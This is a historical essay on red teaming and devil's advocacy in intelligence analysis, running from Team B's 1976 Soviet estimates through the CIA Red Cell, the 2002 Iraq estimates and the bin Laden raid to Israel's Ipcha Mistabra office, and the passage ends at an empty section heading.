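The panel's claim about range is harder to judge because it depended on refuelling. Most agencies thought the Backfire could fly about 2,800 miles out and return without refuelling, but a new CIA study put the figure between 1,850 and 2,100. The panel replied that every Backfire seen so far had a refuelling probe, and that two refuellings would give it a total range of more than 7,000 nautical miles. It also fairly objected to a double standard, since the United States planned to use its own FB-111 against Soviet targets although that aircraft had a shorter unrefuelled radius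 than the lowest estimate for the Backfire.

But the panel's own paper listed evidence against this view, including a small tanker fleet, very little refuelling practice and fairly short training flights. The paper showed that the Backfire could reach the United States under favourable conditions, which is weak evidence that the Soviets built it for that purpose.

On civil defence, the panel cited a 1969 Soviet manual that said shelters and evacuation could limit losses to between 5 and 8% of the urban population. It saw "no reason to believe" that the Soviets would fail to keep casualties acceptable if they continued their efforts. No war tested this. The nearest later figure comes from the 1980 estimate, quoted by Podvig, in which the agencies judged that the United States could destroy more than 70% of Soviet economic value even without its land-based missiles. That figure measures economic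 damage rather than deaths, so it does not refute the casualty forecast, but it does count against the panel's view that the Soviet Union could come through a nuclear war as a viable society. By then the agencies' estimates had already moved some way towards Team B's.

### The anti-submarine system that nobody had seen

American missile submarines were the hardest part of the deterrent to attack. According to the 1975 estimate, the Soviets had little chance of being able to find and track them in the open ocean within ten years. The objectives panel countered that the Soviets had spent heavily since the 1960s on ways to detect submarines without using sound, such as by measuring how they disturb the earth's magnetic field. Given this, the panel found the absence of a deployed system "difficult to understand". In the version of its paper released by the CIA, the panel added that the implication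 "could be" that some such systems were already in service.

The panel wrote "could be", so critics go too far if they say it treated missing evidence as proof. Even so, the inference is backwards. Bayes' rule, applied to a search that has found nothing, gives

$$\frac{P(\text{system}\mid\text{none seen})}{P(\text{no system}\mid\text{none seen})}=\frac{P(\text{system})}{P(\text{no system})}\times\frac{P(\text{none seen}\mid\text{system})}{P(\text{none seen}\mid\text{no system})}$$

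If there is no system, analysts will almost certainly see none, so the denominator of the last fraction is close to 1. The numerator cannot be more than 1. Finding nothing can therefore lower the odds that a system exists, or leave them unchanged if the Soviets could hide it perfectly, but it cannot raise them. Suppose an analyst put the chance of a deployed system at 40% based on the spending alone, and American intelligence had a 50% chance of spotting such a system (both figures are invented). After a search that finds nothing, the chance that a system exists falls to 25%, or stays at 40% if the Soviets could hide it perfectly.

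The panel was right that a large research programme with no visible results needs explaining. But research often fails, and the panel gave no reason to think that a failed programme would have looked different from a hidden success. Its reasoning also meant that each further year without a sighting would have strengthened the suspicion of a hidden success, because the absence would have become harder to explain.

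Team B had better arguments on the same subject. It complained that the Navy kept much of the evidence to itself and that a flat ten-year forecast was unusually confident for an intelligence estimate, and it asked for neutral scientists to review the whole question. These were sensible points. According to Podvig, a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft reported in 1983 that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. The commission could hardly have said so if the submarines had become easy to find.

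### Whether Soviet leaders meant to fight and win

The panel's central claim was about Soviet intentions, which leave less evidence than missiles do. In the early 1990s, under a Pentagon contract, John Hines and two colleagues interviewed senior Soviet officers who had taken part in military planning. According to Podvig, the officers' testimony strongly supported the view that the Soviet Union had not sought a first-strike or war-fighting capability. Officers of a defeated power have some reason to describe their old plans as defensive, and Podvig accepts that such testimony needs support from documents.

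The documents describe a fierce argument among Soviet leaders in the late 1960s and early 1970s, known as the "small civil war", over whether to keep their existing missiles or build ones that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate. The existing missiles were so vulnerable that the Soviet Union would in effect have had to fire first. It chose to build survivable ones. Over the following years it hardened silos and electronics against nuclear explosions, developed missiles that could move by road and rail, and built a command system meant to work under attack.

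This evidence is not decisive, because a country planning to win a nuclear war would also want its missiles to survive. Team B's argument from hardened command posts had a similar weakness, since a country planning only to retaliate would want its command posts to survive too. Podvig's case is stronger where he describes what the Soviets chose not to do. They flight-tested a guided warhead from 1978 to 1980 and then shelved it for four years, although a first strike against silos needs accuracy far more than retaliation against cities does. Soviet plans also called for 6,200 to 6,500 warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles by the early 1980s and no increase after that, whereas the panel thought Soviet leaders wanted a superiority "unrestrained by concepts of 'how much is enough?'" Podvig's list of missiles in service in 1988 adds up to about 6,500 warheads. American intelligence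 had predicted about 10,000 for that year, assuming Moscow would ignore the SALT II limits.

Podvig concludes that Soviet leaders had no plan for winning a nuclear war and lacked the means to do so. The evidence is very strong on capability and good but thinner on plans, because Kataev's papers concern weapons programmes and cannot fully show what the party's leaders would have done in a crisis.

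Podvig's account does support the panel on one point, that Soviet programmes were largely self-generated and not a response to American ones. Podvig found that the main cause was the inertia of a military industry that nobody could restrain. The leadership approved three new missiles at once largely to satisfy rival design bureaus and save money on silos. But the panel took the growth of Soviet programmes as evidence of a deliberate drive for superiority. Its description of the official estimates is also disputable, because an essay in *Watching the Bear*, CIA's retrospective on its Soviet analysis, says that they almost never included the possibility that Soviet programmes were partly a reaction to American policy.

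### The case for the panel

The best defence of Team B starts with the agencies' record before 1976. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, a *Commentary* article, recalled that the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had published evidence in 1974 that the agencies had persistently underestimated Soviet missile forces. He also noted that the CIA had raised its estimate of Soviet military spending from 6–8% of national output to 11–13%. The CIA also reviewed its own record on air defence, missile accuracy and Soviet objectives. Lionel Olmer, the advisory board's executive secretary, said the review was so damning that Bush had to accept the experiment.

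The estimators did underestimate Soviet forces. They did not predict until 1968 that Moscow would soon have more intercontinental launchers than the United States. In 1964 they forecast that the Soviet medium-bomber force would shrink from almost 900 aircraft to at most 510 by 1970, but it still had 650 in 1976. The objectives panel also reported overestimates, such as new medium-range missiles that arrived later than expected or in smaller numbers.

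By the time the board complained, however, the agencies had begun to overestimate at least one important measure. Anderson had called the 1974 estimate seriously misleading because it made the threat look too small. But according to a 1989 CIA review of the agency's past forecasts, cited by Podvig, that estimate projected between about 7,000 and 14,000 warheads on Soviet intercontinental missiles by the mid-1980s. Podvig's list for 1985 adds up to about 6,450, so even the low projection was too high. The critics had correctly identified a run of underestimates but assumed that it was continuing.

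Pipes also offered the panel's influence as evidence that it was right. He wrote that the estimates after 1976 "in every respect excelled" the earlier ones, and that studies under President Carter had confirmed that Moscow was developing a first-strike capability. But the later estimates were worse on missile accuracy. American officials' agreement with Team B is also poor evidence about Soviet missiles, particularly if Team B had helped persuade them.

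Howard Stoertz, who had led Team A, replied to Pipes in a letter to the magazine. He gave Team B some credit for analysts' increased attention to Soviet doctrine, but thought that Soviet behaviour since 1977 cast doubt on Pipes's conclusion. Pipes answered that Soviet writers had toned down their boasts about winning a nuclear war largely because their leaders had learned from the publicity about Team B how much harm the boasts were doing. He had treated the boasts as evidence of Soviet intentions but did not count their toning down as evidence against his conclusion.

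Team B's criticism of method has held up better than its forecasts. The National Institute for Public Policy still endorses the panel's warnings about mirror-imaging and about studying each weapon in isolation, and an analyst can accept them without accepting any of its claims about Soviet aims. Mirror-imaging is a mistake whether the adversary is more or less dangerous than the analyst assumed.

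### Judging a red team before the answer is known

Wallop objected that the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had declined to ask which of the rival estimates was accurate, and could not judge their quality without doing so. Moynihan similarly proposed judging each line of argument by how well it had predicted and explained recent events. Both senators expected Team B to do well, but on the evidence now available it does badly on most of the claims that can be checked.

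Wallop was right that an estimate is meant to be accurate, and a careful procedure is worth having only because it tends to produce accurate estimates. But officials have to decide how far to trust a red team when it reports, and the Soviet figures on missile accuracy took about thirty years to appear in print. Judging red teams by whether they turn out to be right would not have helped anyone setting the defence budget in 1977.

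The committee's complaint that the panel's membership had predetermined its result would have been a good one even if the panel had been right. Pipes tried to avoid this point by comparing his panel to a doctor. Nobody, he wrote, would answer a diagnosis of terminal illness by accusing the doctor of ill will, because the diagnosis is either right or wrong. That is true, but a patient who cannot check the diagnosis would still want to know whether someone had picked the doctor because he often diagnosed that disease.

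A single wrong answer is weak evidence against a procedure. The outcome on missile accuracy might suggest that experts should not exchange drafts and argue face to face, but the same method brought the two sides to agreement on Soviet air defences. Several errors in the same direction, from a panel of known pessimists, are better evidence that the choice of members mattered. Even so, the sample is not large, because Team B's claims were closely related, and the agencies often erred in the same direction too.

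Wallop still had a point, because the committee could have examined much more of the substance than it did. Even without Soviet archives, it could have seen that the anti-submarine inference was invalid and that the panel had an explanation ready for almost any contrary evidence. It could also have tested the charge of mirror-imaging against the old estimates, as the agencies' own staff did when they largely upheld the charge. The committee would then have credited the panel's best criticism and exposed its worst argument without having to decide what Soviet leaders wanted.

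More claims like the panel's Backfire forecast, which gave a number and a date, would also have helped. That forecast was wrong by a factor of about two, and anyone could have found this out in 1984. The panel attached no such test to its view that Soviet leaders placed a high priority on being able to win a nuclear war, and Pipes was still defending that view ten years later.

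## American intelligence red cells, from the 1973 war to the Iraq war

On October 4, 1973, the US intelligence agencies' joint warning report judged a major Arab-Israeli war unlikely in the near future. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel two days later. Later that month, William Colby, who had been Director of Central Intelligence for a month when the war began, wrote to Henry Kissinger that the agencies had failed to give a clear warning. He accepted Kissinger's point that the problem lay less in finding facts than in interpreting them. He proposed "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus". This was to be a permanent part of the agencies' work, unlike Team B, which was a single contest with outsiders.

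### Colby's devil's advocate, 1973-75

Almost everyone agreed in principle, and a staff summary that November predicted that everyone would want a challenge mechanism but would disagree over the details. General Daniel Graham, who later sat on Pipes's panel, had one of his staff play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts in January 1974, and by November the staff had tried the technique three times. Graham was most interested in estimates that had passed unanimously year after year. He suggested attaching a dissent to them, clearly labelled as artificial.

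The Product Review Division, a unit of Colby's staff that evaluated finished intelligence, spent most of 1974 studying how to make the arrangement permanent. The smallest option was to appoint a challenger for a single paper. The division also considered giving the job to an existing unit or to a panel of "three or four very impressive and knowledgeable figures". The largest option was a new office as big as the organisation of national intelligence officers, the senior officials who supervised the drafting of estimates.

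The managers the division interviewed were mostly against this. They thought that analysts and their immediate superiors should work out disagreements early, before a draft was settled, and that many papers were due too soon for anyone to argue the other side. Some objected to the role-playing, saying that an appointed advocate would take increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone knew it was an act. One national intelligence officer asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to think correct. George Carver, who headed the national intelligence officers, thought such views would confuse policymakers.

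The division concluded from the interviews that the options managers found most acceptable were generally those "least likely to have a real impact". It had interviewed mainly past and present managers because no scheme could work without them. That was a good way to learn what they would tolerate, but it gave the people who would be challenged a great deal of influence over the design of the challenge.

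In a February 1975 memo titled "Devilish Advocacy", Carver added that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it is rash to assume they always are. Using a devil's advocate doesn't require that assumption, because one is worth having if the majority is wrong often enough to justify the effort of checking. Carver did have a point about the value of appointed objections, since a reader can learn only from the advocate's arguments and not from the fact that someone objected. Richard Shryock, who ran the Product Review Division, had already drawn much the same lesson. He wanted the challenger to address analysts rather than customers, and to remind the analysts of what they might have overlooked. He also thought the challenger should not read all the current intelligence, so as not to absorb the same preconceptions.

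General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, sent Colby a compromise later that month. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious harm if wrong. The officer would represent dissenting views throughout drafting and, where a mistake could be very damaging, report in writing to Colby or the agency heads. But Wilson left Carver, the head of the national intelligence officers, to decide when to appoint an advocate, and Carver had just written that an elaborate, formal mechanism was not the best way to tackle the problem.

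No known record shows that Colby ever accepted or rejected the proposal. Smaller versions of the idea kept coming up. In 1977 the CIA assigned a panel of senior reviewers to play devil's advocate on selected papers. Five years later the panel was asking for a trial of the technique on one or two subjects, which suggests that little of this work had become routine.

### The CIA Red Cell

A permanent unit was created only after another surprise attack. Two days after September 11, 2001, George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, told the head of the CIA's analysis directorate to create a "red cell" that would, in the words of the CIA's history of the directorate, "think unconventionally" about the full range of analytic issues. Its papers were meant to provoke thought, not to be authoritative, so they did not have to represent the CIA's views.

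The cell was small and consisted mainly of the directorate's own analysts, though some from other agencies did temporary tours there over the years. According to The CyberWire's *The Red Cell*, Tenet wanted people willing to take their analysis "to a whole new zip code". The cell began with terrorism and later covered most regions and subjects. It issued report number 107 on March 13, 2003, so if the reports were numbered consecutively, it was producing about six a month.

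The few public papers show what kind of work it did. The March 2003 report and a memorandum five days later considered what might follow if Saddam Hussein went into exile. The Council on Foreign Relations recommends two memos from 2010 as models for teaching. One warned that the United States could not count on public apathy to sustain West European support for the war in Afghanistan. The other examined what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an exporter of terrorism. Papers like these can draw attention to a neglected possibility, but they don't oblige anyone to defend an existing estimate line by line, as Wilson's devil's advocate would have done.

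The Red Cell was thus close to the modest end of the 1974 options, a small unit outside the main production offices that took up selected topics. By the Product Review Division's reasoning, that made it easy for managers to accept and less likely to affect their work. It had an advantage over Colby's scheme, because a director had ordered its creation within days and its name included the director's title. Its influence is very hard to assess from outside because few of its papers are public, and there is even less evidence of what readers did with them.

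### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

The Red Cell was a year old when the agencies wrote their National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons programmes. Senators had asked for it in September 2002, during the debate about going to war. The estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no weapons stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

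The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) gives the fullest account of how the agencies tested these judgments. It concluded that most of the major judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. Nobody had used a red team, a devil's advocate or any other alternative analysis to question the assumption that Iraq had active and growing programmes. Officials assembled the estimate in about three weeks, mostly from existing papers, when such documents typically take three to six months, and they skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, told the committee's staff that outsiders would only have been an "amen chorus" because nobody held a different view.

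Several agencies disagreed, most importantly about 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. In August 2001 the Department of Energy, which employed the government's centrifuge experts, circulated an eight-page analysis that pointed to rockets instead. The tubes had the same alloy, diameter and length as those Iraq had used for 81-millimetre rockets since at least 1989. Their walls were 3.3 millimetres thick, compared with about 1 millimetre for known aluminium centrifuge rotors. The department called a centrifuge use "credible but unlikely".

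The CIA commissioned a check of its own view. On September 16, 2002, it gave a team of contractors a stack of its data and analysis. They delivered a paper the next day, without having questioned any other agency about its analysis, and concluded that the tubes were consistent with centrifuges and seemed inconsistent with rockets. The Senate Intelligence Committee refused to count this as a challenge and called it an example of "collective rationalization". The case shows how terms of reference can capture a review, since the CIA hired the reviewers, selected their evidence and left them only a day. The agency also left Energy's nuclear experts out of its tests of the tubes. "We were trying to prove some things," a CIA analyst explained to investigators, according to Government Executive's *Managing Information* (2004).

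The Energy Department recorded its dissent about the tubes in the estimate but agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau disputed that, and even it allowed that Iraq "may be doing so" but found the evidence inadequate. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq's small drones were mainly for spreading germs. These dissents were authentic, and those on the tubes and drones came from the agencies with the most relevant expertise. The public version omitted the names of the dissenting agencies and the Air Force's entire objection, so its readers could not tell where the experts disagreed.

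Each dissenter disputed a piece of the case, but nobody was assigned to argue that the whole case might be wrong. A devil's advocate could have done so using material the agencies already had. Analysts took Iraq's use of front companies as a sign that it was buying for weapons programmes, although Iraq also used them to import harmless goods. They discounted human sources who said the weapons did not exist and valued those who said they did. When they found no clear evidence of weapons, they attributed this to Iraqi concealment, much as Team B had explained the missing Soviet anti-submarine system.

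Still, I doubt that an advocate would have reversed the estimate.

The committee itself thought it reasonable, given Iraq's past behaviour, to believe that Iraq had kept some weapons, but it faulted the analysts for presenting that belief as knowledge. Many analysts said that more time would not have changed their basic conclusions. A challenge could realistically have made the estimate less confident, by putting "we judge that" in front of the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. That might have mattered to some members of Congress in the autumn of 2002.

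Congress responded with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004, which created a Director of National Intelligence and made the new office responsible for ensuring that agencies carried out alternative analysis, "commonly referred to as 'red team analysis'", of the conclusions in their products. A 2007 directive made this a standard for analysts to apply "where appropriate". That qualification leaves much of the choice to the analysts who wrote the product, and in 2002 they had seen no need for a challenge.

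In March 2005 the WMD Commission, a presidential panel, recommended formal contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome". It added that these groups must not always take a harder line than the consensus, a tendency it considered a flaw of Team B.

### The Pentagon's analysis of Iraq and al-Qaeda

The weapons estimate went largely unchallenged, but Pentagon staff mounted a determined challenge to the agencies' more cautious view of Iraq's links to al-Qaeda. The staff worked for Douglas Feith, the under secretary of defense for policy, and for Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary, who had advised Pipes's panel in 1976. A consultant told the Senate Intelligence Committee that Feith and Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, were dissatisfied with what the agencies were telling them about connections between terrorist groups.

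The CIA had already stretched the evidence on purpose. For a June 2002 paper, the agency's head of analysis asked the writers to "lean far forward" and see how strong a case they could make for a relationship. The paper disclosed this approach in an opening note and still found no conclusive evidence of cooperation on specific attacks. An analyst on loan to Feith's office from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) reviewed it. She thought it contained excellent evidence of a relationship, which the CIA had tried to explain away, and wrote that the CIA's interpretation "ought to be ignored".

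That July, Wolfowitz had a special assistant prepare a briefing on the links. The assistant drew on work by the DIA analyst and by two naval reserve officers in Feith's office. The slides listed "known" contacts, including a meeting in Prague in April 2001 between Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, and an Iraqi intelligence officer. The agencies doubted that the meeting had happened. Another slide contained the accusation that the agencies demanded courtroom standards of proof and assumed that a secular regime would not work with Islamists.

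The briefing then went to three audiences in six weeks:

- Rumsfeld saw it in early August 2002. Wolfowitz told the staff afterwards that he wanted the two sides to "scrub one another's arguments", and suggested a session at which each would make its case.
- Tenet and other CIA officials saw it on August 15, without the slide criticising the agencies. Tenet later said that he "didn't think much of it", but he postponed a CIA paper on the subject so that his analysts could meet the briefers.
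- Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, and Lewis Libby, the vice president's chief of staff, saw it on September 16, with the critical slide restored. Tenet did not know about this briefing.

The meeting of analysts on August 20 came closest to what Wolfowitz had described. All eight participants interviewed by the Senate Intelligence Committee called it a frank exchange and said it changed some of the CIA paper's wording but none of its judgments. This finding rests on their recollections, because the CIA would not release the draft and had no clear record of who had changed what. Participants had asked the DIA analyst to put her disagreements into footnotes. She refused, saying she was working for a policy office and not as an intelligence officer, so her objections did not appear beside the CIA's view for readers to compare.

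### "Inappropriate" but lawful

Thomas Gimble, the Defense Department's acting inspector general, reported on the affair in February 2007, after his staff interviewed 72 people. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report on the Activities* (2008), Gimble told senators that the policy office had done nothing illegal or unauthorised. But he called its actions inappropriate because it had given decision-makers alternative intelligence assessments that did not clearly show how they differed from the agencies' consensus, and had presented some of them as intelligence products. The available intelligence did not support some of the conclusions, including one of a "mature symbiotic relationship". In the full report, which Senator Carl Levin (2007) released that April, Gimble wrote that both the CIA and DIA had disavowed any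 such relationship.

The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy had rejected a draft of these findings the month before, in *OUSD(P) Comments on Draft of a Proposed Report* (2007). It argued that the work, which Wolfowitz had ordered, was a critique of intelligence and not an intelligence assessment. It said the briefing showed how the reported contacts would look to someone who did not assume that Baathists and Islamists would never cooperate. Senior officials already had the agencies' reports and could see the difference. Tenet had told Congress about contacts going back a decade and about training in poisons and gases. The office warned that Gimble's findings, if they stood, would discourage anyone from challenging intelligence in future. Feith called the distinction between authorised and inappropriate work "bizarre", according to Fox News' *Pentagon Defends Pre-Iraq War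 Intelligence*.

Much of this is persuasive. A defence secretary should be able to have staff look for flaws in an intelligence report, and the assumption about Baathists and Islamists was worth testing. Senator James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, pointed out at the hearing that policymakers' questions had led some CIA analysts to go back to reports they had overlooked. But the slides went beyond critique by presenting a doubtful meeting as a known contact and including a page of findings. Tenet's evidence of contacts and training also falls well short of showing a mature, symbiotic relationship.

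The White House briefing is the hardest part to defend, because Hadley and Libby were told that the agencies' methods had fundamental problems and nobody from the agencies was there to answer. The rules for Team B had at least required both sides to exchange drafts and comment on each other's work. Gimble's draft recommended that the office state the agencies' consensus and explain where the office disagreed. The office replied that this would mean checking every policy paper with the agencies. That may be a fair objection to a general rule, but for this briefing the office could have followed the recommendation by adding one slide.

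Levin, who had conducted his own inquiry for the committee's Democrats, concluded that Feith's office was predisposed to find a significant relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The assignment encouraged that finding, since Wolfowitz had asked for a briefing on links, not on whether any were worth worrying about. Mitchell's *Team B Intelligence Coups* goes further, treating the episode as a subversion of competitive analysis and Team B as its precursor.

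The effect on the decision to invade is much less clear. Levin argued that senior officials' public statements followed the Pentagon analysis more closely than the agencies' reports. He noted that Vice President Dick Cheney had given the name "best source" on the subject to a magazine article based on a leaked paper from Feith's office. But the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the terrorism section of Colin Powell's February 2003 speech to the United Nations did not differ significantly from earlier CIA assessments.

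In both Iraq cases, the presence or absence of a challenge favoured the more alarming conclusion. Levin saw this as manipulation to support a war. The committee attributed the CIA's own boldness on terrorism to the tremendous pressure on its analysts after September 11 not to miss another threat. Both motives could have been present, and either would have made it unlikely that anyone would commission a team to argue that Iraq was less dangerous than it seemed.

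### Probabilities before the bin Laden raid

In the spring of 2011, CIA analysts suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but nobody had positively identified him there. President Barack Obama received several estimates of the chance that they were right. The figures later made public ranged from about 40% to 95%, and some of the low ones came from a team assembled to check the CIA's case. Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put the chance at 60%. He later recalled telling Obama that the circumstantial evidence for Iraqi weapons had been stronger than the evidence for bin Laden's presence. After the raid, Obama said it had been a "55/45 situation".

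Whether these numbers could have changed the decision depends on what a mistake would have cost. If $G$ is the gain from a raid that finds bin Laden and $L$ the loss from one that finds a stranger, a raid is better than doing nothing when the probability $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{L}{G+L}$$

A president who thought the loss half as large as the gain would need a probability above one third, and every one of the published figures would favour going ahead. If the loss were as large as the gain, the threshold would be 50%, and an estimate of 40% would argue against a raid while one of 95% would strongly favour it. (Both ratios are invented, and the formula ignores the chance that a raid fails even if the target is there.)

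The disagreement between the estimators matters less than it seems. A president who trusts a 40% estimate and a 95% estimate equally, and must choose between raiding and doing nothing, can treat them as a single probability of about 68%. The spread is useful if the president can wait, because it may show that more evidence could resolve the disagreement. But it may show only that people who had lived through the Iraq failure trusted circumstantial evidence less than others did. More surveillance would not have resolved that difference, and each week of delay increased the risk of a leak.

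The checks probably helped the decision more by testing the argument than by adding another percentage. A reviewer who looks for another explanation of the compound and finds no good one has told the president something useful, even if the reviewer's own estimate is only 40%. The checks also made it harder to present the case as certain, which was the mistake in the Iraq estimate.

A teaching guide from the Council on Foreign Relations lists the Red Cell's alternative analyses before the bin Laden raid as a success for red teaming. Bin Laden was in the compound, but that is weak evidence of the quality of the estimates, because finding him there was only about 2.4 times as likely if the true chance was 95% as if it was 40%. If the same analyses had preceded a raid on an empty house, the guide would probably contain a different lesson.

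## Israel's devil's advocate office, from the 1973 surprise to October 7, 2023

After the 1973 war, which also prompted William Colby's devil's advocate scheme in Washington, Israel set up a permanent devil's advocate office in the army's Military Intelligence Directorate, known as Aman. Israelis call the office Ipcha Mistabra, a Talmudic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". In September 2023 its head warned that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. On October 7 Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

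### The assumption that failed in 1973

In 1973 Aman believed that Egypt would not try to retake the Sinai peninsula until it could neutralise the Israeli air force, and that it lacked the long-range strike aircraft to do so. This belief, which Israelis call "the conception", began as a reasonable reading of good evidence. Uri Bar-Joseph notes in his Hebrew essay *Between Two Failures* that agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had reported that Egypt's generals thought the same way. But in late October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his commanders that he wanted to go to war without waiting for more weapons. The Mossad obtained a record of the discussion, but the head of Aman, Eli Zeira, and his chief Egypt analyst did not change their view.

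In April 1973 excellent sources warned that Egypt would attack in mid-May. Egypt postponed the attack because Syria wanted to strengthen its air defences first, and Aman grew more confident when May passed quietly. By early October its analysts were explaining the Egyptian build-up along the Suez Canal as an exercise, and later as fear of an Israeli attack.

A second assumption, that Israel would have several days' warning of any war, made the first seem safe. Zeira had promised the cabinet this warning, relying mainly on listening devices that Israel had planted near the canal. On the eve of the war he kept the devices switched off, despite pressure from senior officers, and the leaders who were counting on them did not know. On October 5 he also held up an intercepted cable in which Iraq's ambassador in Moscow reported that Egypt and Syria had told the Soviet Union they were going to war.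 A devil's advocate could have attacked the conception, but would have had no reason to question a warning system that the leaders believed was working.

The government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the chief justice. It heard 58 witnesses over 140 sessions and published its interim report on April 1, 1974, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*. The commission criticised the state's reliance on Aman alone. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis* reports that it recommended that the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry do their own analysis and that the prime minister have an intelligence adviser. Those measures relied on authentic dissent, since each agency would report its actual view.

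Aman also made changes of its own. *The Devil's Advocate* (David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza, 2023), a Hebrew history of the office, traces three practices to the war and the commission's conclusions: competition between the agencies, a type of document in which analysts could record a different opinion, and the devil's advocate office.

### How the office works

Its official name is the Control Department, a name Sternberg and his colleagues dislike because it sounds mechanical. Colonels have usually headed it. The office works for the head of Aman and sits outside the research division, which writes the estimates, so it does not answer directly to the people it criticises. It is small, and its staff are fairly experienced researchers with no stake in a particular estimate.

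In the chapter *Control Through Four Stories* of the same book, three former members of the office, Shmuel Even, Shlomo Kashi and Victor Israel, describe how it operated. It issued dozens of papers a year, but only a few were formally labelled "ipcha mistabra". These papers used evidence and reasoning to argue against the prevailing estimate, whether or not the head of the office believed the argument. If readers found the opposite case plausible, they had a reason to re-examine the estimate.

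In 2008 Amos Yadlin, then head of Aman, required the research division to answer every ipcha paper in writing. The two sides then had to debate the paper in front of him or the head of research. This was a sensible guard against analysts ignoring the papers, because they were free to disagree but had to give reasons.

The office's papers also went to people outside Aman, including the prime minister's staff. Even so, *Intelligence Supervision*, a book review from the Israeli security institute INSS, reports that the office was more effective when the head of Aman trusted the head of the office.

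Tamir Hayman, who led Aman from 2018 to 2021, decided to turn the office into a civilian body, although an officer still headed it in September 2023. Civilians may have less to fear for their careers, but they also lack a colonel's standing among generals. The volume of intelligence had also grown enormously. According to the INSS review, Sternberg and his colleagues thought this was widening the gap between the office's few staff and the organisation they were supposed to check.

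### The record between the wars

Even, Kashi and Israel warn that they are giving one side's testimony about events they took part in. Their best-known case is Lebanon, where Israeli troops held a strip of the south in the late 1990s. Aman judged that if the troops left without Syria's agreement, Hezbollah would carry its attacks into Israel. On March 27, 1998, Even, who then headed the office, argued in an ipcha paper that a unilateral withdrawal would significantly reduce attacks for at least the next few years. He reasoned that Hezbollah, Syria and Lebanon had long wanted Israel out and would not give it cause to return.

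Kashi, who took over in November 1999, made much the same forecast for almost the opposite reason. He thought Hezbollah did not want Israel to leave, because the group would then lose its claim to be defending Lebanon. Aman's leaders discussed the office's papers and rejected them.

Prime Minister Ehud Barak's office was more receptive, but Barak had already told the army that he would leave Lebanon by July 2000 with or without a Syrian deal. The papers gave him arguments for something he already meant to do. After the withdrawal that May, attacks on the border fell. Hezbollah concentrated on a disputed area near Shebaa, where it abducted soldiers in October 2000. Another abduction led to war in July 2006. The 1998 forecast was fairly accurate, but Even went too far in a second paper in 1999, predicting that Hezbollah would not act against the northern border at all. Yossi Baidatz, a former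 head of the research division, called the Lebanon papers the office's greatest success.

The office was also right that Hezbollah had anti-ship missiles, but this made no difference. In April 2003 Kashi was teaching naval intelligence officers, who chose to discuss whether Hezbollah had weapons designed for use against Israeli ships. The accepted view was that it did not. Kashi asked them whether Iran made anti-ship missiles, whether it would refuse them to Hezbollah, and whether Hezbollah would turn them down. Their answers implied that Hezbollah probably had some, so he searched the intelligence files and found several reports that it did, some of which pointed to the C-802 missile.

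Kashi wrote to the navy's researchers, received no reply and did not press them. On July 14, 2006, a missile struck the Israeli warship Hanit off Beirut and killed four of its crew. The navy's researchers had drafted an answer to Kashi in 2003 but never sent it. They knew about the reports but saw no logic in Iran giving such a sophisticated weapon to a terrorist organisation.

The most successful challenge in the chapter came from outside the devil's advocate office, elsewhere in Aman. In January 2006 a major in the technology section, identified only as Y., circulated a paper suggesting that Syria was building a nuclear reactor near Deir ez-Zor. Fearing colleagues' ridicule, he called the paper "outside the box" and presented it as a kind of ipcha mistabra. He recommended searching the area for suspicious buildings near the river, and imagery analysts identified the right one that July.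 In November 2006 the devil's advocate office wrongly wrote that Syria's activity was at an early stage. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007.

Y. knew the subject well and thought the reactor was a real possibility, so this was much closer to authentic dissent than to devil's advocacy. But having a respectable format for odd ideas seems to have made it easier for him to speak up. This benefit of the office would not show up in a count of its correct forecasts.

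In August 2010 the office wrote an ipcha paper on Egypt at Yadlin's request. It argued that the security establishment opposed a handover from President Hosni Mubarak to an heir, and that public anger was building. The research division neither circulated a response nor held the debate that Yadlin's rule required. But one section head invited the office to present its case on January 17, 2011, eight days before the revolution began. When his analysts asked the presenters what they personally expected, the presenters agreed with the research division that an orderly succession was most likely, but they saw a greater risk of mass protest than it did.

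A few months later the office predicted that Bashar al-Assad would survive the uprising in Syria, while the research division thought he probably would not. Assad stayed in power until December 2024. The former officers concede that the office's reasoning was not necessarily correct, since Russia and Iran intervened to save him.

The former officers also reject judging the office by how often it was right. They point out that if it were more accurate than the research division, the army should replace the division with it. They argue that an office that costs so little needs to be right only a few times to be worth having. This is partly persuasive, but Kashi was right about the missile and the navy gained nothing from it. By their own account, the office had little ability to change estimates or policy.

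### The trouble with a standing dissenter

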